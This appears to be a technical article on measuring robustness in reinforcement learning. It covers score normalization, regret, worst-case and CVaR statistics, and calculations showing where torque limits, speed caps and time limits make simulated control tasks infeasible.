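| Pusher (an arm that pushes an object) | −23.97 | PPO policy, default physics |
| Unitree G1 (a humanoid) | 37.30 | PPO policy, default physics |
| Car racing | 900 | Return at which the task counts as solved |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 0 | Largest possible reward |
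| U-shaped maze | 5.5 goals in 300 steps | Kinematic ceiling |

A score of 100 therefore means different things in different tasks. On the lunar lander, it is the return one trained policy achieved, and a better policy can exceed it. In the reaching task, the reward is the negative distance to the goal, so a policy could score 100 only if the hand were at the goal from the first step. In the U-shaped maze, 100 is the kinematic ceiling, a limit on how many goals the ball can reach in the time available, presumably calculated from the distances and the maze's speed cap. This anchor comes closest to being the highest return any policy could achieve, but it too is a single number for all versions of the maze.

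### Twenty algorithms and 220 conditions

The largest comparison in Chen and colleagues covers 6 standard and 14 robust algorithms on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Eight of the algorithms learn by interacting with the simulator (online), and 12 learn from fixed recordings (offline). Each group has its own 110 changed conditions, 220 in total, and each condition changes one factor, such as gravity or motor strength. The researchers train each algorithm with five random seeds and test every policy for 20 episodes per condition. They average scores over the conditions within a factor, then over the factors within a task, then over tasks, so a task with many conditions does not outweigh the others.

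The 100 episodes per condition come from only five policies, which limits the precision of the mean score. Suppose the policies differ from one another with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the episodes of a single policy vary with a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of the mean is then √(10²/5 + 20²/100) = 4.9. Unlimited test episodes would reduce it only to 4.5, and reducing it further would require more training runs. Chen and colleagues therefore resample the training seeds when they compute confidence intervals.

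The test conditions fall into four severity levels, Q1 to Q4. For the three simulated walkers, Q1 multiplies gravity, a body-shape factor or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1. Q2 uses 0.8 and 1.2, Q3 0.7 and 1.3, and Q4 0.6 and 1.4. The levels rank conditions by distance from the default value, so a higher level is not necessarily harder. In the reaching task, the motor-strength factors for Q1 to Q4 are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 2, so Q4 doubles the arm's motor strength while Q3 cuts it to a tenth.

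Most of the algorithms trained under default physics, so every level is outside their training range. DR-SAC, the version of domain randomization in this comparison, trained the walkers with factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Its Q1 conditions are at the edge of that range, and only Q2 to Q4 are outside it.

The robust algorithms' average lead over the standard ones shrank from 10.3 points at Q1 to 5.1 at Q4.

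This comparison between groups also reflects how good the underlying learning algorithms are. Most robust algorithms add something to a standard one, and Chen and colleagues separately calculated how much each gained over its own base. Three methods that learn to predict future motion from recordings scored 9.8 points above the average of the six standard algorithms, but only 2.5 points above IQL, the standard algorithm on which all three are built (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9). Most of their apparent advantage came from IQL. Online methods gained more over their own bases, with an average of 5.5 points for those that change the learning procedure and 6.6 for those that change the simulated environment.

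### A lower ceiling looks like a loss of robustness

The anchors in *RobustRLlib* are the same for every algorithm and under every shift. Substituting the identity J = J* − regret into the formula for the score gives

S(π, c) = 100 (J*(c) − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin) − 100 regret(π, c) / (Rmax − Rmin).

When a change in the physics lowers the ceiling J*(c), the score falls even if the policy's regret stays the same.

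The U-shaped maze, whose anchors are 0.23 and 5.5 goals, illustrates how large this effect may be. Chen and colleagues tested it with up to 40 newtons of added dry friction. Suppose the true ceiling is 5.5 goals without added friction, and strong friction lowers it to 3.0. The 3.0 and the policy's results in this table are invented.

| | Ceiling | Goals reached by the policy | Regret | Normalized score |
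|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default friction | 5.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 71.5 |
| Strong friction | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 50.7 |

The policy's score falls by 21 points, but a perfect policy's score would fall from 100 to 52.6. The policy is therefore much closer to the best possible result than it was before, even though a reader would normally take the drop for a lack of robustness.

An easier condition can hide a rise in regret, as happened with the lighter pendulum rod. Most levels for the walkers include factors both below and above 1, so an average over a level can mix conditions with lower and higher maximum achievable scores.

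Anchors could follow the ceiling only if someone estimated it for every condition, for example with a reference policy, and that would multiply the cost of a test with 220 conditions. A cheaper precaution is to compare two policies under the same condition. The ceiling then cancels:

S(π₁, c) − S(π₂, c) = 100 (regret(π₂, c) − regret(π₁, c)) / (Rmax − Rmin).

The gains over a base algorithm are true differences in regret. The comparison between standard and robust algorithms is harder to interpret, because online and offline algorithms faced partly different tasks and make up different shares of the two groups. Four of the six standard algorithms are offline, compared with eight of the fourteen robust ones.

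The shrinking advantage is also hard to interpret. Robust training may help less against large changes. But if the range between the lower anchor and the ceiling also halved between Q1 and Q4, the 5.1-point lead at Q4 would be about the same fraction of that range as the 10.3-point lead at Q1. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing the ceiling at each level.

### The share of nominal performance

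Another way to score a condition is to divide the policy's result by its own result under default, or nominal, physics. This shows which changes hurt a particular policy most. Chen and colleagues did this with π0.5, a large model that controls a two-armed robot from camera images and instructions, on the task of inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The model retained 95% of its nominal performance at the largest change in gravity they tested and 33% at the strongest image blur.

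Ranking policies by the share of their original score that they retain favors those with low original scores. A policy that drops from 90 to 60 retains 67%, and one that drops from 60 to 50 retains 83%, but the first still scores higher under the new conditions.

The share also depends on where the scale has its zero. Returns in the Pusher task are negative, so dividing one by another is meaningless. If a return falls from −24 to −60, the "share" is 250%. Normalized scores avoid this by measuring from the lower anchor. If that anchor is the random policy's return of −146.2, a policy that falls from −24 to −60 retains 71% of its nominal score. If it were another weak policy's return, say −100, the same fall would leave 53%. A random policy is a reasonable lower anchor, but any claim that a policy "keeps half its performance" depends on that choice.

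In *RobustRLlib*, Chen and colleagues tested their strongest online and offline robust algorithms on Hopper and Pusher while changing several conditions at once. On Hopper, they varied friction, link mass and motor strength, pushed the torso at intervals with a force of 119 newtons, added noise to the torques, and delayed each action by one or two 8-millisecond control steps. The combination lowered scores more than any single change did and left both algorithms below half of their nominal scores. Delay alone reduced the Hopper score by about two-thirds, because a hopping robot that reacts late falls over.

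The Pusher test used much wider ranges, which the researchers took from an earlier study of a real arm. Link masses ranged from 0.03 to 32 times their default, motor strength from 0.18 to 5.7 times, and joint damping from 0.02 to 1,800 times. An arm with a fifth of its normal motor strength and a thousand times its normal damping may hardly move in the 100 steps of an episode, whatever policy controls it. Some of the loss on Pusher could therefore come from the best possible score being lower, and the share of nominal performance doesn't distinguish this from regret.

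### Average, CVaR and minimum

A policy that does well in most conditions can have a high average score even if it fails completely in a few. The average also depends on which conditions the researchers include, so adding easy ones raises every competent policy's average. The minimum score is the result under the worst condition, so improvements under other conditions don't change it.

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) report both worst-case and average scores in *RRLS*, a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning. For each simulated robot, they vary up to three physical parameters, divide each parameter's range into equal steps, and test every combination. The worst-case score is the lowest result on this grid, and the average score is the mean across the grid. In the published comparison, they trained each algorithm with ten random seeds and ran five episodes per seed under each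 condition.

Their normalization differs from that of *RobustRLlib*. A normalized score of 0 matches TD3, a standard algorithm trained at the default parameters, and a score of 1 matches M2TD3, a worst-case training algorithm. Both reference scores are measured under the same changed conditions as the score being normalized. The following figures are averages over five tasks.

| Algorithm | Worst case | Average |
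|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 scores highest on the worst case and domain randomization scores highest on the average, as expected, since each is trained to maximize that measure. RARL, the method of Pinto and colleagues in which an opponent pushes the robot, scores better than TD3 on the worst case but worse on average. It would therefore be a worse choice than TD3 for an engineer who expects mostly ordinary conditions. Zouitine and colleagues take this result as an example of how robust training can produce policies that lack practical use.

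Unlike fixed anchors, these moving anchors keep the average score the same when a change in physics lowers every policy's average return by the same amount. But a score of 1 means only that a policy equals M2TD3, which may itself be far below the ceiling. The formula also divides by the gap between the two reference algorithms, so scores become unstable when that gap is small. On the humanoid standing-up task, domain randomization had a worst-case score of 0.04 ± 4.1 and M2TD3 had 1.0 ± 3.32. These figures are too uncertain to support a ranking, but the table's averages give them the same weight as those from each of the other four tasks.

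Differences between minimum scores need more careful interpretation than differences between averages, because the two policies may do worst in different conditions. One may do worst with a heavy torso and the other on a slippery floor. These conditions have different ceilings, so the ceilings no longer cancel when one minimum is subtracted from the other.

At α = 10%, CVaR over conditions is the mean score in the worst tenth of them. It rises when a policy improves in those conditions, but it doesn't show how the losses are distributed among them. It also depends on which conditions the test includes. Suppose a grid has 100 conditions, ten of them hard. CVaR is then the mean over the hard ones. If the researchers add 100 easy conditions, the worst tenth contains twenty conditions, only ten of them hard, so CVaR goes up while the minimum stays the same. Infeasible conditions affect both scores.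 With a sparse reward, a single infeasible condition gives every policy the same minimum, and CVaR is the same for every policy once a tenth of the conditions are infeasible.

Not every robustness benchmark uses such a score. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer more than sixty tasks and ways to disturb a policy's sensor readings, its actions or the physics. They usually report performance in the original (deployment) environment, and mention CVaR, the worst case and the average over changed environments as alternatives that other researchers use. In one experiment, they trained PPO with noise in the reward and tested the policies without it. Their results suggest that such noise in training can improve performance in an undisturbed test, but they don't show how the policies cope with changed physics. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and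 Training* (2024), a survey, describes both *RRLS* and *Robust Gymnasium* as young libraries with limited adoption, so there is no settled convention.

### Why an estimated minimum is too low

Unlike the average, the minimum tends to come out too low. Researchers estimate the expected return under each condition from a limited number of episodes, and the lowest of these estimates tends to be one that fell below its true value by chance.

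Suppose a pendulum policy has an expected return of −160 under each of 100 conditions, so its true minimum is also −160. If single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 40 and the test runs 20 episodes per condition, each estimate has a standard error of 40/√20, or about 9. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, any one estimate has only a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard errors too low, but the chance that at least one of the 100 is that low is 90%. On average, the lowest estimate falls about 2.5 standard errors below the true value, so the measured minimum would be about −182 even though the policy performs equally well in every condition.

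The error in the worst-condition score grows with the number of conditions, from about 1.5 standard errors with 10 equally good conditions to 3.2 with 1,000, so a finer grid makes the same policy look worse. The error also lowers the score of a policy whose episodes vary more, even if its expected returns are the same. CVaR at 10% has a smaller error, about 1.7 standard errors for 100 conditions.

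The worst-case score also depends on whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging over seeds. Zouitine and colleagues describe their worst-case figures as averages over ten seeds, which suggests that they find the minimum for each seed first. Each condition's estimate would then use five episodes. In the pendulum example, the standard error would be 18 and the expected minimum about −205. Averaging ten such minimums reduces the noise but does not bring the expected result closer to −160. Averaging over the seeds first would give 50 episodes per condition and a minimum of about −174, but it would hide a condition under which only some of the ten policies fail.

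The shortfall is smaller when one condition is worse than all the others by many standard errors, because that condition will almost always have the lowest estimate, which is then nearly unbiased. Using the same random starting states under every condition also helps, because unlucky starts lower all the estimates together. If the errors in the estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the shortfall for 100 equal conditions drops from 2.5 to about 1.8 standard errors.

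A grid also produces an error in the other direction, because the true worst case may lie between two grid points. In that case, even a perfectly measured minimum over the grid is too high. The two errors may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

Researchers can easily correct for this noise by running new episodes under the condition with the lowest estimate and reporting only the new average. The new episodes weren't used to select the condition, so their average is an unbiased estimate for it. In the pendulum example, it would be −160 on average. Mixing the old episodes with an equal number of new ones would bring back half the error and give about −171.

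If the first round did not pick the worst condition, the re-test will overestimate the true minimum on average. When several conditions have similarly low estimates, researchers can re-test the ten lowest with many more episodes, select the worst, and measure it again with a third, separate set of episodes.

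## How limits on torque, speed and time bound the return

Pendulum, MountainCar and CartPole are simple enough to show where a change in physics makes success harder, impossible or easier for every policy. The limits given here come from calculations using the tasks' documented equations and constants, not from published test results.

### Limits of the machine and limits of the program

A real machine has limits that software cannot remove. Its motors have a maximum torque, its feet can push sideways only as hard as friction allows, and friction in its joints drains energy. Simulators add other limits, such as speed caps and rules about when an episode ends. According to *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post by the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, time limits are optional and exist for practical reasons, such as keeping an agent from wandering in circles forever.

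If the robot fails a test because its motor is too weak, it needs a stronger motor, but if it fails because of the simulator's speed cap, the real robot may never fail that way.

Speed caps are common. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) uses the same pendulum and speed cap as Gymnasium, with time steps of 0.05 seconds. The pendulum in CSuite, another collection of practice tasks, has a `max_speed` parameter. In the Farama Foundation's *Point Maze*, where a policy pushes a ball through a maze, the simulator limits the ball's velocity to 5 metres per second to keep it from growing without bound. Physics engines also have caps. Nvidia's PhysX, for example, limits how fast it separates overlapping bodies.

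Real motors also have a top speed, because their torque falls as they spin faster. But Pendulum's speed cap applies even when gravity is accelerating the rod, so it removes energy that a real rod would keep.

Even on a real machine, the torque limit can be set in software. *Analytic Estimation of Region of Attraction of an LQR Controller* (2022) describes experiments on a real pendulum whose motor can deliver 6 N·m. Gravity exerts a torque of at most about 2.98 N·m on this pendulum, so the motor could lift it directly. To make the task harder, the experimenters limited the controller's output to 1.49 N·m.

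They also simulated a long, light pendulum and a short, heavy one. All three versions have the same product of mass and length, and so the same maximum torque from gravity, but their moments of inertia vary tenfold. A motor limited to half that torque can hold each pendulum still at up to 30 degrees from upright. But the long one swings about three times as slowly as the short one, so it needs more time for the same manoeuvre.

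### Where the motor can hold the rod

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) writes out the equation of motion for Gymnasium's Pendulum:

angular acceleration = (3g / 2l) sin θ + (3 / ml²) τ,

where θ is the angle from upright, m the mass, l the length, g = 10 the gravitational acceleration and τ the motor's torque, at most 2 newton-metres either way. Multiplying by the rod's moment of inertia, ml²/3, turns the right-hand side into two torques, (mgl/2) sin θ from gravity and τ from the motor. The motor can hold the rod still only if it can cancel gravity, which requires

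|sin θ| ≤ 4 / (mgl).

The table applies this to four rods. Its last column gives the speed a rod needs at the bottom to reach the top without the motor.

| Mass and length | Gravity's largest torque (N·m) | Motor can hold the rod within | Coasting speed (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.25 | any angle | 10.95 |
| 1 and 1 (default) | 5 | 23.6° of upright | 7.75 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 11.25 | 10.2° of upright | 6.32 |
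| 5 and 0.5 | 12.5 | 9.2° of upright | 10.95 |

A policy that lets the default rod come to rest 20 degrees from upright can still recover. If the rod's mass and length are both 1.5, it falls from that angle and the policy has to swing it up again. With the lightest rod in the table, the motor can overcome gravity at every angle, so the policy doesn't need to swing the rod back and forth.

The holding range depends only on the product of mass, length and gravity, so doubling gravity shrinks it as much as doubling the mass does. Gymnasium users can set g when they create the task, but they have to edit the code to change the mass or length.

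### Energy, swings and the clock

Raising the rod from hanging to upright takes mgl joules, which is 10 for the default rod. A motor that pushes with its full 2 newton-metres through half a turn adds only 2π joules, or about 6.3, so one swing is not enough.

For small angles, the rod swings from one side to the other in π√(2l/3g) seconds, which is 0.81 seconds for a length of 1 and 0.99 seconds for a length of 1.5. Larger swings take somewhat longer. From a hanging start, the default rod needs between two and three swings. A rod with mass and length both 1.5 needs slightly more than five, so it takes over five seconds to get within 60 degrees of upright and stay there.

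An episode lasts ten seconds, and Packer and colleagues require the rod to stay up for the last five. If their modified task keeps the original torque limit and time step, no policy can get this rod upright within the first five seconds when it starts at rest at the bottom, so every such episode fails, even though a good policy would have the rod upright well before the episode ends. Episodes that start with the rod higher up can still succeed, so the highest possible success rate under this condition is above zero but below 100%.

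More time does not always help, because friction can stop the swings from growing. Gymnasium's pendulum has no friction, but the experimenters with the 6 newton-metre motor assumed a damping coefficient b of about 0.1 for their real one. Damping produces a torque of b times the angular velocity against the motion. When the pendulum swings from an angle A on one side to A on the other, the motor adds at most 2τA of energy. Friction removes about (π/2) b ω A², where ω is the pendulum's natural frequency in radians per second. Since the loss grows with the square of A, the swings stop growing at

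A = 4τ / (πbω).

*Analytic Estimation of Region of Attraction of an LQR Controller* also covers a torque limit of one eighth of gravity's largest torque, or about 0.37 newton-metres. With ω at about 4.7 for the real pendulum, its swings would stall at roughly 1 radian (less than 60 degrees) from the bottom, however long the episode lasted. This does not prevent the paper's experiments, which concern a controller that balances a pendulum already near upright, a task that can be feasible even when the same machine cannot swing the pendulum up.

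### When the speed cap makes swing-up impossible

A rod that coasts from the bottom to the top converts its kinetic energy, ml²ω²/6, into the mgl joules it needs for the climb. Here ω is its speed at the bottom, so

ω = √(6g/l).

At the default length, the rod needs a speed of 7.75 radians per second at the bottom to coast to the top, just below the simulator's cap of 8. For lengths under 0.94, the required speed exceeds the cap, so the rod can't coast to the top. The motor can still push on the way up, which supplies the missing energy if the rod is light enough. Mass doesn't affect the required speed, but the missing energy grows in proportion to mass, while the motor adds at most 6.3 joules per half turn.

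A rod of length 0.5 and mass 5 needs 25 joules to rise from the bottom to the top. At the speed cap, it leaves the bottom with 13.3 joules of kinetic energy, and the motor can add at most 6.3 on the way up, for a total of 19.6. The rod turns back after 1.96 radians (112 degrees). It can never pass the bottom any faster, so later attempts can't get it higher, and swing-up from rest is infeasible.

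The motor is strong enough to swing this rod up, and only the speed cap makes swing-up impossible. Without the cap, a policy that always pushes with full torque in the direction of motion would get the rod over the top on its sixth swing, about four seconds into the ten available. To get over the top, the rod would have to pass the bottom at 9.5 radians per second or more, which the cap prevents.

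Even so, a policy can succeed in up to about 5% of episodes under this condition, because the random start sometimes puts the rod close enough to upright for the motor to catch it before it falls. A policy that succeeds in 4% of episodes would therefore be close to the best possible result, although its score looks like complete failure.

At a length of 0.5, the speed cap starts to prevent swing-up at a mass of roughly 2.5. Packer and colleagues test masses only up to 1.5, so the cap does not make any of their rods infeasible. With the default rod, the coasting speed exceeds the cap once g is above 10.67, and at g = 17 the rod can no longer swing up from rest, even with the motor pushing all the way.

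### MountainCar's cap, wall and step limit

The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page gives the equations for a car in a valley. At each step the policy pushes left, pushes right or does nothing, and the simulator computes

new velocity = velocity + aF − G cos(3x),

new position = x + new velocity,

where a is −1, 0 or 1, F = 0.001 is the engine's push and G = 0.0025 is the gravity constant. The simulator cuts the velocity back to 0.07 in either direction. The valley floor is near x = −0.52, the goal is at x = 0.5, and a wall at x = −1.2 stops the car on the left. As the Farama Foundation's *Classic Control* overview notes, the car is underpowered for the climb. The slope pulls with up to 0.0025 and the engine pushes with 0.001, so the car has to rock back and forth like the pendulum.

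The speed cap puts an upper bound on the return, however strong the engine is. A car that starts at x = −0.5 has to travel 1.0 to reach the goal, and it can cover at most 0.07 per step. It therefore needs at least 15 steps, each with a reward of −1, so its return cannot exceed −15. Starting positions vary between −0.6 and −0.4, and the average bound over all of them is −14.8. The average return must therefore lie between −200, the return of a failed episode, and about −15.

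The speed cap can also make the climb impossible. To coast from the valley floor to the goal, the car needs a speed of about √(1.33 G) at the floor. This speed is 0.058 at the default G and exceeds the 0.07 cap once G is above about 0.00368. Beyond that point, the engine's default push of 0.001 can still get the car over the hill until G reaches about 0.0051.

In their random version, Packer and colleagues vary the push and a parameter they call mass, which ranges from 0.001 to 0.005. Its default is 0.0025, the same as the gravity constant G, so it is probably G under another name. Raising G strengthens the pull of the slope without changing the effect of the push. In ordinary mechanics, a heavier car would instead accelerate less under the same push, while its acceleration from the slope would stay the same.

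The goal is unreachable in the corner of that range where the push is weakest, at 0.0005, and G is largest, at 0.005. Under the equations on the Farama Foundation page, even a car that leaves the valley floor at the speed cap and pushes right all the way turns back near x = 0.26, short of the goal. The same holds for the modified task in the 2018 study if its code kept the cap.

The car could not reach the goal even without the speed cap. It gets farthest by rolling down from as far left as possible, but the wall stops it at x = −1.2. If it starts from rest there and pushes right, it turns back near x = 0.39, short of the goal.

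The cap makes only about 0.6% of the combinations in this range infeasible, so it would hardly change an average over the range. But on a grid that includes the corner, every policy would have a minimum return of −200.

The 110-step rule for success that Packer and colleagues use excludes far more conditions. With half the default push and the default gravity constant, the car needs at least four swings of 36 steps or more, or at least 144 steps in total, so no policy can succeed. Such conditions limit the success rate of every algorithm equally, which would explain why A2C and PPO had the same success rate in the random version. The match could also be due to chance, and deciding between these explanations would require a calculation over the whole range.

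### What the floor allows

A robot on level ground moves forward by pushing backward against the floor. Friction limits that push to μ, the coefficient of friction, times the force with which the feet press down. The feet press harder during landing and not at all while the robot is in the air, but over whole strides the average force equals the robot's weight, mg. The average forward acceleration is therefore at most

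μmg / m = μg.

At μ = 0.2, a very slippery floor, friction limits acceleration to about 2 metres per second squared. A robot starting from rest needs at least 4.5 seconds to cover 20 metres, the distance that counts as success for the simulated walkers of Packer and colleagues. At μ = 0.8, the minimum is 2.3 seconds. Real walking robots take much longer, so the bound is loose for a straight walk.

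The bound on the return becomes tighter when a robot has to brake, turn or climb. At 3 metres per second and a friction coefficient of 0.2, no policy can turn the robot in a radius of less than 4.6 metres. With the same friction, the robot cannot stand on a slope steeper than about 11 degrees without sliding.

Mass cancels out of all these bounds, so loading the robot doesn't change them. The load still matters because the legs have to carry it with the same motors. Raising the friction relaxes the bounds, but it improves the best possible return only if friction was limiting that return. Friction probably wasn't the limit in Kim and Sreenath's friction sweep.

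### A time limit that hides good policies

In CartPole, a policy earns 1 point for every step in which it keeps the pole up. The time limit caps the return at 200 in the older version and 500 in the current one, according to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page. An episode also ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Like the time limit, these thresholds are rules of the program rather than physical limits, since a strong enough motor might recover a pole from 15 degrees.

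In the older version, the time limit makes the highest achievable return exactly 200 under any condition where some policy can reliably balance the pole to the end. Regret is then 200 minus the return, so computing it doesn't require a reference policy. A longer pole or a weaker push doesn't change this maximum until balancing becomes impossible from some starting positions.

Two policies that both last 200 steps receive the same score, even if one barely keeps the pole up and the other could recover from a hard push. Suppose one policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dropping the pole at each step, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Their mean returns depend on episode length.

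| Chance of a drop per step | Limit of 200 steps | Limit of 500 steps | Limit of 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 198.0 | 487.7 | 6,321 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 199.8 | 498.8 | 9,516 |

The policy that fails ten times as often scores less than 1% lower over 200 steps, but a third lower over 10,000. The 200-step version that Packer and colleagues use therefore cannot show much difference between good policies, and the perfect in-range scores of A2C and PPO do not show that their policies would last equally long on a real cart. Longer episodes would distinguish such policies without changing the physics.

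### Changes that raise the ceiling

A change in physics can also make a task easier. In Pendulum, the motor can hold the rod at any angle if the rod's mass times its length is 0.4 or less. If the product is no more than about 0.55, the motor can still lift the rod from rest in a single sweep, using the speed gained near the bottom. Almost every rod in the light and short corner of the extreme version meets this second condition, but the default rod does not.

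The speed cap limits the return a policy can earn from a hanging start, whatever the rod's mass and length. At 8 radians per second and 0.05 seconds per step, the rod turns at most 0.4 radians per step, so it needs at least eight steps to reach upright. The angle penalty alone over those steps comes to 31, so the return cannot exceed −31.

In MountainCar, a policy's return can rise when the engine gets stronger, even though the policy is now further from optimal. With a push of 0.005 and the default gravity constant, the engine can overcome gravity everywhere on the slope, so a policy that always pushes right reaches the goal from x = −0.5 in 23 steps, for a return of −23. Suppose a policy trained with the default engine took 110 steps from the same start, and still rocks back and forth with the stronger one. If it now reaches the goal in 60 steps, its return rises from −110 to −60, but its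 regret is at least 37 because a return of −23 was available.

In Point Maze, a speed cap limits how much a stronger motor can help. Suppose a ball starts from rest and has to roll 10 metres along a straight corridor, without having to stop at the end. With an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it reaches the cap of 5 metres per second after one second and arrives after 2.5 seconds. Doubling the acceleration shortens this to 2.25 seconds, and doubling it again to about 2.13. No motor can bring it below 2 seconds, because that is how long 10 metres takes at the cap. Even a perfect policy will therefore gain less and less as a test increases motor strength in equal steps.

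## Telling a policy's failure from a task no policy could do

For a system as simple as a rod or a car on a track, testers can calculate the highest return any policy could get, at least approximately. Nobody can do this for a walking robot with a heavy torso, because its best return depends on where and when every step lands. Testers can still find lower and upper bounds on that best return, and use them to work out how much of a drop in score could be due to the new physics.

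### Two bounds on the ceiling

Every policy's expected return under a condition is a lower bound on the ceiling, whether the policy came from training or from an engineer's rule of thumb. An upper bound has to cover policies that nobody has built, so testing more policies never produces one. It takes an argument about the task itself, such as the energy a climb needs or the distance a speed cap allows. If L is the lower bound and U the upper bound, then

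L − J(π, c) ≤ regret(π, c) ≤ U − J(π, c).

Suppose a policy scores 100 with default physics, the most the reward formula allows, and 40 with a heavy load. An energy calculation shows that no policy can score above 50 with that load, and a reference policy trained for the load scores 45. The table shows how each piece of evidence narrows the possible explanations for the 60-point drop.

| Evidence | Ceiling with the load | Points due to the load | Points due to the policy |
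|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own scores | 40 to 100 | 0 to 60 | 0 to 60 |
| Energy calculation added | 40 to 50 | 50 to 60 | 0 to 10 |
| Reference policy added | 45 to 50 | 50 to 55 | 5 to 10 |

Better training could recover at least 5 points and at most 10. In this example, the calculation is more informative than the reference policy, and it needs no computing time.

The split also depends on the default ceiling. If the reward formula allowed up to 104 points instead of 100, the policy might already have had up to 4 points of regret before the load was added. The load would then account for 50 to 59 points, and the rise in regret for 1 to 10.

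The lower bound is also uncertain, because 45 is an estimate. If the reference policy's episode scores have a standard deviation of 12 and the test ran 20 episodes, the standard error is 2.7. Two standard errors below 45 is 39.6, slightly below the tested policy's 40. With 500 episodes, that figure would be 43.9. Anyone who trains several reference policies and keeps the best should also measure it again on new episodes, as with a worst-condition score.

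Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a different bound on regret in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, which proposes a method for adapting policies to changed physics. Their bound is the sum of the change in the ceiling between the two conditions, the policy's regret under the training condition, and the change in the policy's own return. (They take the largest difference over all states, but this example uses single numbers for simplicity.) If the ceiling with the load is 47, the bound is 53 + 0 + 60 = 113, while the actual regret is 7. Xu and colleagues use the bound to argue for training that shrinks the last term. It doesn't help with diagnosis, because a heavier load raises the bound even when the policy is doing as well as any policy could.

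### Five sources of evidence

Training a reference policy for each condition takes a lot of computation. On the 15 × 15 grid of Usaratniwart and colleagues, five training runs per condition would come to 1,125 runs, against five for the policy under test. Testers can avoid most of this computation by training reference policies only where the score falls sharply, and by starting each one from the tested policy's network. If they keep the best version found during training, including the starting one, the reference policy cannot end up worse than the tested one, apart from sampling noise. But it may keep behavior that doesn't suit the new condition. A robot that has learned to run with long strides may never try the short ones it needs on a slippery floor, so some reference policies should start from scratch.

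Trajectory optimization searches for the best sequence of actions from one starting state, without using a policy. For Pendulum, that means choosing 200 torques. The search usually improves one sequence gradually and can get stuck on a mediocre one, so its score is a lower bound on the best achievable score. This holds only after someone has replayed the sequence in the simulator to confirm the score. The method works poorly for walking, where a slightly earlier footfall can turn a good step into a fall. If random pushes hit the robot during the episode and the search uses them in advance, the score may instead be higher than any real policy could achieve.

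Reachability analysis works backward from the goal to find every state from which the machine can still reach it in time. It can prove that a task is impossible, which training cannot. On a grid of 360 angles and 161 speeds, Pendulum has about 58,000 states. Trying 21 torques in each state at each of 200 steps takes about 240 million small calculations, which a laptop can easily do. Hopper's state has 11 numbers, so even 50 values for each would give about 5 × 10¹⁸ states, too many to check this way.

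To prove that a condition is infeasible on such a grid, the analysis has to count a cell as able to reach the goal if any point in it might be able to. If the starting state is still outside the counted cells, no policy can succeed from there. A proof of feasibility has to count a cell only if every point in it can reach the goal. Many analyses of larger machines prove neither result for a band of states in between.

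A scripted expert is a hand-written controller. For MountainCar, one line that pushes the car in the direction it is already moving is enough. Such a script takes little effort to write and proves feasibility as well as a trained policy does. The heavy, long pendulum rod needs more than five seconds to swing up, so a script that pumps energy into the rod and then balances it would eventually succeed but miss the five-second deadline. This would show that the deadline rather than the motor makes the test impossible. Writing a script for a humanoid is much harder, and a clumsy one may score far below the best achievable score.

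Logs of how often the motors are at their limits are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the easiest to misread. In MountainCar the engine is either off or at full push, so a good policy's log shows full push almost all the time, even on an easy hill. A policy can also apply full torque in the wrong direction. For the pendulum, the energy the motor adds in each swing is a more useful measure. If the motor adds 2 of the possible 6.3 joules per half turn, the policy is using about a third of the available energy, and the torque limit isn't yet holding it back. It also helps to log how often the simulator's speed cap cuts a velocity, because the torque log doesn't show this.

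### When the reference policy is the weaker one

A reference policy's score is an upper bound only if its training found the best policy. Researchers often call such scores upper bounds, and two recent results show how wrong this can be.

In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) trained agents without rewards on recordings of simulated walker, cheetah and quadruped robots. The agents received a task only at test time, as a small set of recorded states labelled with rewards. The recordings came from robots with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and joint damping, and Jeen tested the agents at 1.0 and 2.0 times. For comparison, he trained an oracle on recordings made under the test condition. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) describes this oracle as an upper bound on expected performance.

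An agent without memory matched the oracle on two of the three robots at 1.0 but fell short on all three at 2.0. An agent with memory, which summarized the preceding 32 steps, slightly beat the oracle on the cheetah and the quadruped at 2.0, even though it had never trained on robots that heavy.

Jeen thinks the oracle's recordings explain the result. An exploration program produced them by moving each robot around for 5 million steps. When a robot's mass and damping were doubled, the program had trouble reaching many of the states that a lighter robot reaches easily, so the oracle had poorer data to learn from. Jeen adds that comparisons among the tested agents remain valid.

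If he is right, the error is worst where an accurate ceiling matters most. A heavy load makes both the task and exploration harder, so the reference policy learns less and the estimated ceiling is too low. The load then appears to cause a loss that a better policy could have avoided. Any training method that selects conditions with high regret would also miss these conditions. A simple precaution is to use the highest score that any policy, including those being tested, has obtained under a condition as the lower bound on its ceiling.

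*DreamSAC* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the second result. Its method learns to predict how a scene will change, then trains a policy inside those predictions. One test uses Reacher, a task in which a jointed arm has to touch a target and the policy works from camera images. Pre-training used a single camera position, and the test moved the camera by up to 90 degrees. A standard model trained directly on the new views, labelled an empirical "upper bound" in the supplement, scored about 954, while DreamSAC scored about 321.

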